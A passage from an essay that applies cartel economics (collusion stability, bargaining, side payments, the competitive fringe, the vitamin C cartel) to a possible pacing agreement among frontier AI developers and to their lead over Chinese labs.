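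Having more firms may still make a cartel harder to sustain, even though the number of members made no detectable difference to how long cartels lasted in that study. Suppose that 60 out of 100 three-firm industries could sustain a cartel, but only 10 of 100 ten-firm industries could. Those 10 would probably have unusual advantages, such as stable demand, so their cartels might last as long as the other 60. A comparison of how long the 70 cartels lasted would leave out the 90 ten-firm industries in which no cartel could survive.

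Trade associations are one such advantage because they give a large group a place to negotiate and a way to collect information about members. Among the 81 cartels, those with a trade association were less likely to collapse on their own, but antitrust authorities were more likely to end them, possibly because an association leaves more evidence.

The selection can also work the other way, because firms that can keep prices high just by watching each other have less reason to risk an illegal agreement (Fonseca, Li and Normann 2018, *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*). In their experiments with two, four and six firms, pairs did this more easily than larger groups. Two-firm industries may therefore be missing from the cartel records because their firms can keep prices high without a cartel.

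When the European Commission reviews a merger, it considers whether the remaining firms would be likely to collude without an agreement. In *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2010) used its decisions to work out when it expected such tacit collusion. An earlier version of the study, covering 62 candidate mergers, found that the Commission virtually never expected it among more than two firms. The cartels that authorities prosecute are very different, often with many more members of much less equal size. The merger cases show only what regulators believed, but that belief matches the experiments.

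### More teams in an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, suggests that more competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

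Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts safety slightly improves its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams cut safety until the gain and the cost are equal, at

s = µ / (e × n),

or choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI. The table applies the formulas when µ and e are both 1.

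| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, capability matters much more than cutting corners, and enmity is low. If µ (the relative importance of capability) is 5 and e (enmity) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The danger falls because only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. AI developers can test each other's public models, so they are probably closer to knowing everyone's capability, and when capabilities are known, adding teams always increases the danger.

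The table also shows that teams take more risks when they know more. This is weaker evidence against embedded evaluators than it seems, because the model includes no agreements that information could help enforce, and evaluators wouldn't have to tell rivals how capable a developer's AI models were.

### Fewer firms with more resources

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Mergers could also help in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of those resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

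In the model, firms race at an expected loss once their number passes a critical level. Wioletta Dziuda, who helped create the model, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The same critical number determines whether limits on computing power make AI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. When the number of firms is below the critical number, it also lowers the chance of disaster, because firms that expect to gain from AGI spend more on making it safe. When the number is above it, more resources raise the chance of disaster. A limit on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in a small industry and less likely in a large one. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors, then giving them enough support to work on both safety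 and capability. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research.

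| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95%, the most the model allows | 15 months | 81% |
| All labs follow the common rule that suits them best | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the figures for three labs, taking the length and the risk from an AI Futures Project scenario, and derived the other figures from these, so they are much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Each lab in a larger group causes a smaller share of the total danger and has more rivals whose customers it could win, so it has more reason to speed up. That calculation assumes that splitting the industry among more labs doesn't itself create danger. If each additional lab brings its own risk, each may spend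 less on research as the number of labs grows, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises as that number goes from one to five.

An agreement becomes more valuable as the number of labs grows. A common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points with two labs and by 75 with four or five. But more labs also increase the temptation to break the agreement, so it may be harder to keep when it is most needed.

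The models differ on whether one company's restraint would spread. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda expect rivals to slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, when N labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five, so a company that hopes to lead by example has a better chance in a small group.

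### Where five developers fall

Five developers are probably too many for restraint to spread and last without an agreement. Groups of four or five sellers never achieved this in Huck and colleagues' experiments, and European regulators hardly ever expect it among more than two firms. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's training pause may have been worthwhile anyway, but neither company should count on the other four developers to follow.

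Five developers are few enough for an explicit agreement with outside evaluators. Larger cartels have survived for years, even though they had to hide from the authorities. A pacing agreement could operate openly if the law allowed it, and it might not have to last as long. The biggest threats would be disputes over how to revise the terms and a single developer that sees little danger.

Restraint could also start with fewer than five developers, because the leaders could leave out any that are still far behind the frontier. If three developers were close to the frontier, each would have to be about 71% confident in each of the others, instead of 84%, in a game with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. But the number of developers may also grow. Three Chinese developers at the frontier would bring the total to eight and the number of pairs from 10 to 28. If each developer had a 10% chance of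 being reckless, the chance that at least one was would rise from 41% to 57%.

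## Why leading and trailing developers want different agreements

Most of the cartel models so far assume identical firms, which would all want the same terms. AI developers differ in how good their models are, how many chips they have and how long they can go without profits, so they are likely to disagree about what to restrict. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, quotes an early survey by Levenstein and Suslow in which bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes.

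### Small shares and impatient firms

Suppose one firm in the price-setting market described earlier gets a fraction s of the joint profit. Ivaldi and colleagues show that it will keep the agreement only if

δ ≥ 1 − s.

Three firms with equal shares each need a discount factor of 0.67. If their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, they need 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 respectively. The 0.72 estimated earlier would be enough for three equal firms but not for these unequal ones, because the smallest would cheat.

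Firms can sometimes solve this problem by giving a larger share to whichever member is most tempted to cheat. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, studied firms that differ only in patience. Each needs a share of at least 1 minus its own discount factor, and the shares can't add up to more than 1, so n firms can collude if their average discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, proved that no collusion is possible below this average.

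In an earlier example, a firm that urgently needed money had a discount factor of 0.61, while its two partners had 0.72. Their agreement failed with equal shares, but it can hold if the impatient firm gets 40% and the others get 30% each, because the impatient firm needs only about 39% and each partner about 28%. Every member therefore has a reason to exaggerate its need for money. But the impatient firm may not get the larger share. In Andersson's model, two firms take turns making offers, and the patient one can hold out for better terms because it loses less by waiting.

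AI developers can't easily hand customers to one another, but they could give a tempted member a shorter wait between models.

### When the leader has the least to fear

A leader may be the hardest member to satisfy because it would do well without an agreement. Suppose two developers share customers equally, and each customer brings in 40 above cost for the weaker model and 60 for the better one. In a price war, the leader can charge 20 more than its rival and still win every customer, so it earns 20 per customer while the follower earns nothing. The follower will keep the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.50, but the leader's must be at least 0.75. Giving the leader 60% of the customers makes both minimums 0.60. If the leader's advantage were 40 instead of 20, it would earn as much in a price war as from half the customers under the agreement, so it would not keep to an equal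 split however patient it was.

Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, objected that firms can punish a leader more harshly than this. The follower can threaten to set a price so low that the leader would earn nothing by matching it. The follower would sell nothing at that price, so the threat costs it nothing, and the leader needs no more patience than it would if the firms had equal costs. But the follower risks having to serve every customer at a loss if the leader doesn't match its price.

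Firms with unequal costs may also want different prices. If nobody will pay more than 100 and sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, a firm with a unit cost of 20 would like to charge 60, and one with a unit cost of 40 would like to charge 70. Richard Schmalensee's *Competitive Advantage and Collusive Optima* (1987) compared four ways for such firms to collude, including bargaining over how to divide their joint profit. Miklós-Thal notes that Schmalensee didn't examine whether firms would keep to the terms they agreed on.

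Extra capacity can have a similar effect to lower costs. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003) found in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* that when the smaller firms together can't serve the whole market, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity. Suppose three firms can serve 120 customers between them, but there are only 100. If each can serve 40, the critical discount factor is 0.33. If they can serve 70, 30 and 20, it rises to 0.58, because the largest firm can take many customers by cheating and its rivals, with room for only 50 of the 100, can't punish it severely. Once the smaller firms together can serve everybody, only total capacity matters. In AI, a developer with most of the chips may therefore be harder to hold to an agreement during a shortage than when chips are plentiful.

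Ivaldi and colleagues cite experiments with two-seller markets, where players with equal costs cooperated more often than those with unequal costs. Firms' relative positions also change over time. In *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, Fershtman and Pakes (1999) found collusion hard to sustain when one firm fails to keep up with its competitors' advances.

### A freeze, a ceiling or a cap on growth

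The form of an AI agreement largely determines who gains from it. In the table, a leader starts with 10 units of computing power and a follower with 4, and both expand as fast as the rule allows.

| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Follower as a share of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Growth of up to 50% a year | 22.5 | 9 | 40% |
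| Up to 5 more units a year | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Common ceiling of 12 units | 12 | 12 | 100% |

A freeze locks in the leader's position. A percentage cap lets the leader add 12.5 units while the follower adds 5, which more than doubles the gap between them, even though the cap looks more even-handed than a freeze. Under a common ceiling, the follower can catch up if it can afford the chips.

A leader that fears losing its position should prefer a freeze, and one that expects to pull further ahead should prefer a percentage cap or no agreement. A follower should prefer a ceiling well above its current level unless it hopes to overtake the leader, because a ceiling would only let it catch up. A company with plenty of chips but a weaker model might accept a percentage cap on computing power but reject a freeze on capabilities.

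Amodei's proposed speed limit would narrow the lead if it bound only the leading developer, but preserve it if it bound everyone. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law that copied it would help Anthropic's rivals catch up.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This promise is reassuring to a leading developer, but a trailing one could reasonably take it to mean that it will stay behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader slows down so that its rival can catch up and then pace alongside it.

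### What leaders and followers said in 2026

Meta's position is roughly what one would expect from a trailing developer. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In a post quoted in Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026), he argued that labs have a "strong natural incentive" to align their agents because nobody would want agents that don't do what they ask. He also pointed to legal liability. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026), placed him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

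Barmann (2026) thought Zuckerberg was trying to protect Meta's chance of catching up (*You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*). That is plausible, but Zuckerberg did not reject all restraint. He accepted that AI firms could pause over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). A few days later he signed the White House accord, which doesn't limit speed, so a trailing developer can sign it and keep catching up.

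Musk's response is harder to explain, because he endorsed Amodei's essay even though SpaceXAI also trails the leaders. He may worry more about the danger than Zuckerberg does, or he may expect a speed limit to slow Anthropic more than his own company. He also risked nothing by agreeing before anyone had written down terms. Hassabis was more careful and reserved judgement on the details, which leaders and followers have the most reason to disagree about.

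The theory supports Karpf's suspicion that a leading developer will propose terms that favor itself. But a trailing developer's objections deserve the same suspicion, and an agreement that favors the developer who proposed it can still be better than a race.

### An experiment on falling behind

Followers may also be more willing to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with pairs of people who played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending with each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and the players split it if they were level.

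Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. A player who won or tied the race could lose all earnings from it. The probability of this loss rose in proportion to the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Even at the highest risk, players had a strong incentive to make an unsafe move. If both played safe for nine rounds, each earned 59. A player who made a single unsafe move against a rival who played safe would win the whole prize, unless the 10% chance of losing everything came up, so their expected earnings were about 99.

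Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions was confirmed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. They did take more risks when the maximum was only 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

The finding in the title is exploratory and fragile. In one statistical model, after a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left each player's first move out of the model. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafely, though this could easily be chance. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because players got ahead by making unsafe moves.

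The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler model, a player's odds of choosing unsafely more than doubled if the rival had just done so. Some of this increase may come from pairs in which both players were aggressive from the start, and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.057) in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

A laboratory game can show whether people respond to incentives as a theory predicts, because the experimenter controls the payoffs. It can't show how strongly a company would respond, because companies have boards, staff, investors and regulators, and the runner-up in AI can still earn billions. In the game, a player's accident also harmed only that player. A better test of the effect of falling behind would give one player a head start at random, so that position didn't depend on earlier choices. For now, the experiment is better evidence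 that developers need to see each other's restraint than that followers are especially reckless.

### Paying a developer to hold back

If an agreement costs one member much more than the others, the others can compensate it. Cartels have often done this by setting quotas on how much each member may sell and paying members that sell less than they could. *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Hattori, 2021) compares two firms that agree on a common price with two firms that agree that the lower-cost producer will serve the whole market and pay the other to stay out. The table applies the model to unit costs of 18 and 22, with sales equal to 100 minus the price.

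| | Profit of low-cost firm | Profit of high-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 312 | 0 |
| Common price of 60, equal sales | 840 | 760 |
| Low-cost firm sells everything and pays the other | 997 | 685 |

With a side payment, the lower-cost firm makes everything, which produces the highest total profit, but the high-cost firm would rather have a common price. Unequal costs are usually found to make collusion harder, but Miklós-Thal found that they generally make it easier when side payments are possible.

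Dairies that rigged bids for school milk in Florida paid cartel members not to bid, and an undercover detective posing as a New York trash hauler paid more than $790,000 in dues and compensation to other haulers. Payments can also replace price wars as punishment. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) showed that when firms can see rivals' sales but not their prices, punishments that fall equally on everyone can't sustain any collusion, but making firms pay compensation for exceeding a quota, as described earlier, can.

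Which AI developers would have to pay the others would depend on the agreement. A freeze would require the leader to compensate followers for giving up the chance to catch up, while a low common ceiling might require followers to compensate the leader.

Cash is a poor way to buy off a follower, according to Stafford and Trager (2022) in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft about rival states. A follower that receives a lump sum can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the follower can no longer catch up, and a follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. They suggested that the leader instead share some of its technology if the follower gives up the most dangerous research. The follower then stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only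 if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build weapons.

AI companies could pay one another in kind in several ways:

- **Licences.** A follower could sell the leader's model instead of training its own. It would keep its customers, but it would depend on the leader and might lose the ability to resume the race.
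- **Safety tools.** The leader could share these cheaply and would benefit if rivals had fewer accidents. They would help a follower meet a safety standard but wouldn't make up for a long pause.
- **Computing power.** The leader could rent chips to a follower at a low price for serving customers. Evaluators would have to check that the follower didn't use them for training.
- **Equity.** The leader could give the follower some of its shares, which would fall in value if the follower's racing hurt the leader.

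Shares in the leader work better as compensation for a follower that accepts a freeze than as a deterrent to racing. Suppose a freeze costs the follower $2 billion and gains the leader $5 billion. If the leader is worth $1.5 trillion, about 0.13% of its shares would cover the follower's loss. But if the follower then raced and the leader lost its $5 billion gain, the follower's shares would fall by only about $7 million. The follower would need a 40% stake for its loss on the shares to match the $2 billion it gained by racing.

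The leader could instead hand over shares in monthly instalments, each after evaluators had confirmed that the follower was holding back. In Hattori's model, paying before each period of restraint stops the payer from cheating by withholding the money, but gives the recipient more to gain by taking it and breaking the agreement. Paying afterwards gives the recipient less to gain by breaking the agreement, but lets the payer withhold the money. Cautious developers might therefore leave each instalment with a trustee.

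## Developers outside the agreement

Compensation may bring a reluctant developer into an agreement, but probably no terms would attract every company that trains AI models. Economists call the firms outside a cartel its competitive fringe. These firms can expand while the members hold back, so a cartel's survival depends partly on how fast the fringe can grow.

### When a group is stable

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), called a group of firms stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining. The definition covers only which firms join, and assumes that members keep their promises. They proved that a stable group always exists if its members set the price and each outsider is too small to affect it. The outsiders earn more than the members because they can sell as much as they like at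 a price the members keep high.

The outlook is worse when outsiders are as large as members. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds studied this case in *Losses from Horizontal Merger* (1983), using the market described earlier, in which identical firms compete on quantity. The table shows five firms that have no production costs and would earn a joint profit of 100 if they all cooperated.

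| Firms restricting output together | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 25 |
| 4 | 11 | 44 |
| 5 | 20 | – |

When four firms cooperate, they halve their output and the price doubles, so they earn no more than before. The fifth firm responds by doubling its output, which it sells at twice the price, and its profit rises fourfold. No group in the table is stable, because any member would earn more by leaving.

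The result depends on who moves first. In Selten's model, where the cartel fixes its output before outsiders choose theirs, the outsider has less room to expand. Each of the four members earns 12.5 and the outsider earns 25. A member would earn only 11 if it left, and the outsider only 20 if it joined, so the group of four is stable. Developers might similarly do better with a public limit that is hard to reverse than with one they could quietly drop when a rival expanded.

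Outsiders gain more slowly when AI developers agree to slow down than when a cartel cuts output, because the developers in the agreement lose few customers until an outsider's models are nearly as good as theirs.

### Restraint that also benefits outsiders

A slowdown also reduces the risk of disaster for companies that don't take part. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied the same problem among countries, which have no higher authority to enforce their treaties. He found that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

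A simplified version shows why. Suppose a player who holds back loses 1 but gives every player, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. No player would hold back alone. Three players who held back together would each get 0.9 in benefits and lose 0.1 overall, but four would each get 1.2 and gain 0.2.

The stable coalition therefore has four members. If one left, the other three would no longer find restraint worthwhile and would stop, so the one that left would lose its 0.2. A fifth player gets 1.2 by staying out and only 0.5 by joining. The stable size is four however many players there are, so the coalition achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as the number of players grows.

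| Number of players | Total gain with four members | Total gain if everyone holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 100 | 116 | 2,900 |

A larger benefit makes the coalition smaller, because restraint becomes worthwhile with fewer members. In the earlier example of five equal labs, each lab's pause cost it $2 billion and saved every lab $1.2 billion. Only two labs would pause, gaining $0.4 billion each, while the other three would gain $2.4 billion each.

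*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that a coalition can be large if its members cooperate only partly. Suppose each member's cost rises with the square of how much it holds back. If members hold back as much as is best for all of them together, at most three will stay. If each gives its partners' benefits only a quarter of the weight it gives its own, up to nine will stay. Each member holds back the same amount in both cases, so the looser agreement achieves three times as much restraint in total. A larger group can achieve more even if each member holds back less. For example, five developers that each wait 45 days hold back more in total than two that each wait 90.

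### Getting outsiders to join

A minimum-participation clause cancels the agreement unless enough players join. If the clause requires all five of five players, each chooses between 0.5 and nothing, so all of them join. But if one refuses anyway, the other four would still gain 0.2 each by going ahead without that player, so a player that expects them to do this will stay out.

Trade measures work by penalizing players that stay out. A player that leaves a coalition of five or more avoids the cost of 1 and gives up 0.3 of benefit, so a penalty above 0.7 is enough to keep it in. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.1 by refusing to trade with outsiders. Once eight players have joined, the rest want to join too, but a coalition of five, six or seven shrinks back to four. Trade measures can therefore complete a large coalition more easily than they can start one.

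The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used both methods. It required ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the harmful chemicals before it took effect. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

The AI equivalent of a trade measure would be for governments and cloud companies to refuse models from developers that don't meet a standard. That would be a serious threat to a new American company that needed American chips and customers, but a much weaker one to a Chinese developer with a large home market.

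### The vitamin C cartel

Roche of Switzerland, Takeda of Japan and the German companies BASF and E. Merck formed a vitamin C cartel in January 1991. They divided sales according to their 1990 market shares and met every three months to check one another's figures against trade statistics. The price rose by more than 30% while costs barely changed, according to *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021).

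In the mid-1980s, researchers at a Chinese government laboratory discovered a cheaper way to make vitamin C that also worked at a smaller scale. China controlled exports closely at first, then encouraged production in the 1990s, and more than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market by 1995. When the cartel set its 1995 quotas, it wrongly assumed that outsiders would sell no more than they had in 1994. It collapsed in August 1995.

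Igami and Sugaya estimated how much each member gained by keeping to its quota instead of cheating for the three months it would take the others to find out. Roche, the largest producer with the lowest costs, had the strongest reason to cooperate at first and the weakest by 1995, when its gain had probably turned negative. This estimate assumes a discount factor of 0.8 a year. In their model, the cartel would have been unstable almost from the start with a lower factor and could have lasted longer with a higher one.

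Chinese competition and slowing growth in demand both contributed to the cartel's collapse. Igami and Sugaya found in a 2017 draft that weak demand mattered at least as much as Chinese exports. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the cartel might have survived either problem alone.

The vitamin E cartel also had four members and some outside competitors, but it lasted from 1990 until American authorities prosecuted it in 1999. Those competitors were small, and Chinese production grew much more slowly than it did for vitamin C, so a cartel can evidently survive when the producers outside it stay small.

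The Chinese vitamin C makers went on to dominate the world market. By the late 2000s they were restricting their own exports and facing antitrust cases for it.

### Who the outsiders are in AI

An agreement among the five American frontier developers would leave out three overlapping groups. The first is Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Makers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are especially hard to restrain, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. New companies are the third group. Few can afford to train a frontier model, but a slowdown gives them more time to catch up, and they might recruit researchers who dislike the members' restraint. (Trailing companies inside the agreement pose a different problem, since they can bargain over its terms.)

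Like the vitamin C makers, China's developers have government support and have found cheaper methods. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese firms take a leaner approach, while American firms spend heavily on computing power, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, a July 2026 report by ChinaTechNews.com.

### How far behind they are

Estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading ones mostly fall between four and nine months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 it also found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026), Ahmed put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months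 and attributed it to export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on copying.

Other estimates compare test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These numbers may come from different tests, so they don't show a steady trend. A small gap in scores can also represent many months of work, particularly on a test the best models have nearly mastered.

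*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the gap in months also depends on the method, because developers release models at irregular intervals. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a follower releases one that scores 105 in August. The follower is seven months behind the January model and one month behind the July model. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the gap four months.

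All these figures describe released models. If American developers keep their better models internal for longer than Chinese developers do, the true gap is larger.

### How copying shortens the gap

A follower can avoid some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers by training its model on a leader's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American developers now cooperate to detect such copying, as described earlier.

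Followers also learn from leaders' published research and from seeing that something is possible. Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from these sources, but the amount matters a great deal for a slowdown.

### The argument that the lead limits a slowdown

Amodei accepts that outsiders limit what his plan can achieve. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that democratic countries can slow down only as far as the American lead over authoritarian rivals allows. If U.S. companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

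If followers advance at full speed whatever the leaders do, leaders that are seven months ahead could stop completely for seven months or go at half speed for 14 before the followers caught up. Either way, the leaders would end up seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but a seven-month lead is too short to allow that much delay.

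The specific limits Amodei proposes would use up less of the lead. Lifland estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if consistently followed, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this figure was slightly too low. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that even the longer wait could fit within a seven-month lead.

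According to Berkowitz, Sacks and other Silicon Valley figures objected that slowing down simply lets adversaries catch up. Leavy (2026) took a similar view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. These critics and Amodei agree that a slowdown uses up the lead but disagree about whether the safety gained is worth it. Part of the lead is also useful as a margin for error. If developers planned a six-month slowdown because they believed their lead was seven months, but it was really four, they would fall behind.

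In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. A slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factors such as manufacturing and energy. The commercial danger is also uncertain, because some American businesses would hesitate to give a Chinese developer their data and might not switch as soon as its models caught up. An open-weight model is a greater threat, because an American cloud company can run it without sending data to China.

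### What could make the lead last longer

Followers that depend on copying the leaders will slow down when the leaders do, because they will have less to copy. *America First*, a Substack essay, calls it very plausible that coordinated pacing in the United States would also slow open models elsewhere, though it describes this as speculation. The table shows how long a seven-month lead would last if the leaders went at half speed.

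| Source of the followers' progress | Followers' speed | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All from their own work | Full speed | 14 months |
| Half from their own work, half from copying | Three-quarters speed | 28 months |
| Half from their own work, after leaders block all copying | Half speed | Indefinitely |

In the second row, the leaders end up 14 months behind where they would otherwise have been, twice the delay in the first row. Gaining a year this way would require about 42% of the followers' progress to depend on the leaders, and gaining two years would require about 71%. The real effect would take time to appear, since followers could first finish copying existing models. The third row is also optimistic, because leaders can make distillation harder but can't stop rivals from reading research or hiring people.

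Export controls on advanced chips directly slow China's developers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's computing power at ten times China's and estimated that this gave America a lead of one to two years. Chinese models have trailed by only seven months, presumably because copying and efficient methods make up some of the difference. Export controls also limit how many customers a Chinese developer can serve from its own data centres, which would help keep the fringe small, as in the vitamin E market. They do much less to limit the use of an open-weight model that American cloud companies can run on their own chips.

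Chip controls could also encourage China to build a chip industry that no longer depends on American suppliers. The lead might then grow for a few years and shrink later, so developers would be unwise to assume that a lag measured today will last. The vitamin C cartel made a similar assumption about Chinese exports. Developers could instead let their speed limit vary with the measured gap, but one impressive Chinese release might then end the slowdown before anyone knew whether the gap had closed.

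If Chinese developers slowed down too, the size of the American lead over them would no longer limit the slowdown. Private companies can't arrange this alone, and supporters of an agreement with China disagree about how to get one. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States would have the best chance of engaging China on safety if it first defended its advantage in computing power. In November Amodei again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

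Lifland thinks the slowdown has to last longer than any lead, so he would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Barrett's logic partly supports both positions. China has little reason to join if it expects American developers to hold back anyway, which is an argument against pausing first without conditions. But its participation would matter a great deal, because its developers could soon take the lead if the Americans stopped. A player has a stronger reason to join when its refusal would end everyone's restraint. Lifland's plan to resume development if talks fail works like a minimum-participation clause,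 provided China believes the pause would really end.

So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each side learn about accidents, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country's developers can advance AI.

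## Firms that meet in several markets

An agreement among AI developers might be easier to keep if its members also competed in other markets, a situation economists call multimarket contact. Google and Meta, for example, both sell advertising, so if one broke the agreement, the other could in principle retaliate by competing harder for advertisers. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when such contact helps firms cooperate.

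### When a second market helps

Meeting the same rivals in several identical markets does not change whether a firm will cheat on an agreement. If a breach in one market brings retaliation in all of them, a firm that cheats will do so in all of them at once. With two markets, it gains twice as much by cheating and loses twice as much afterwards, so it makes the same choice as it would with one.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, identified an exception. Taxes, managers' pay and difficulty in raising money can make each extra dollar of profit worth less to a firm than the last. Cheating in two markets then brings less than twice the benefit of cheating in one, while losing cooperation in both does more than twice the harm of losing it in one.

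Otherwise, a second market helps only if firms have a stronger incentive to cooperate there than cooperation in that market requires. Suppose two firms with a discount factor of 0.65 split a profit of 1 per period equally in each of two markets. Each firm discovers its rival's cheating after one period in the first market and after two in the second. In each market, a firm that cheats takes the whole profit until it is discovered and gets nothing afterwards.

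| | Value of restraint | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Market with fast detection | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Market with slow detection | 1.43 | 1.65 |
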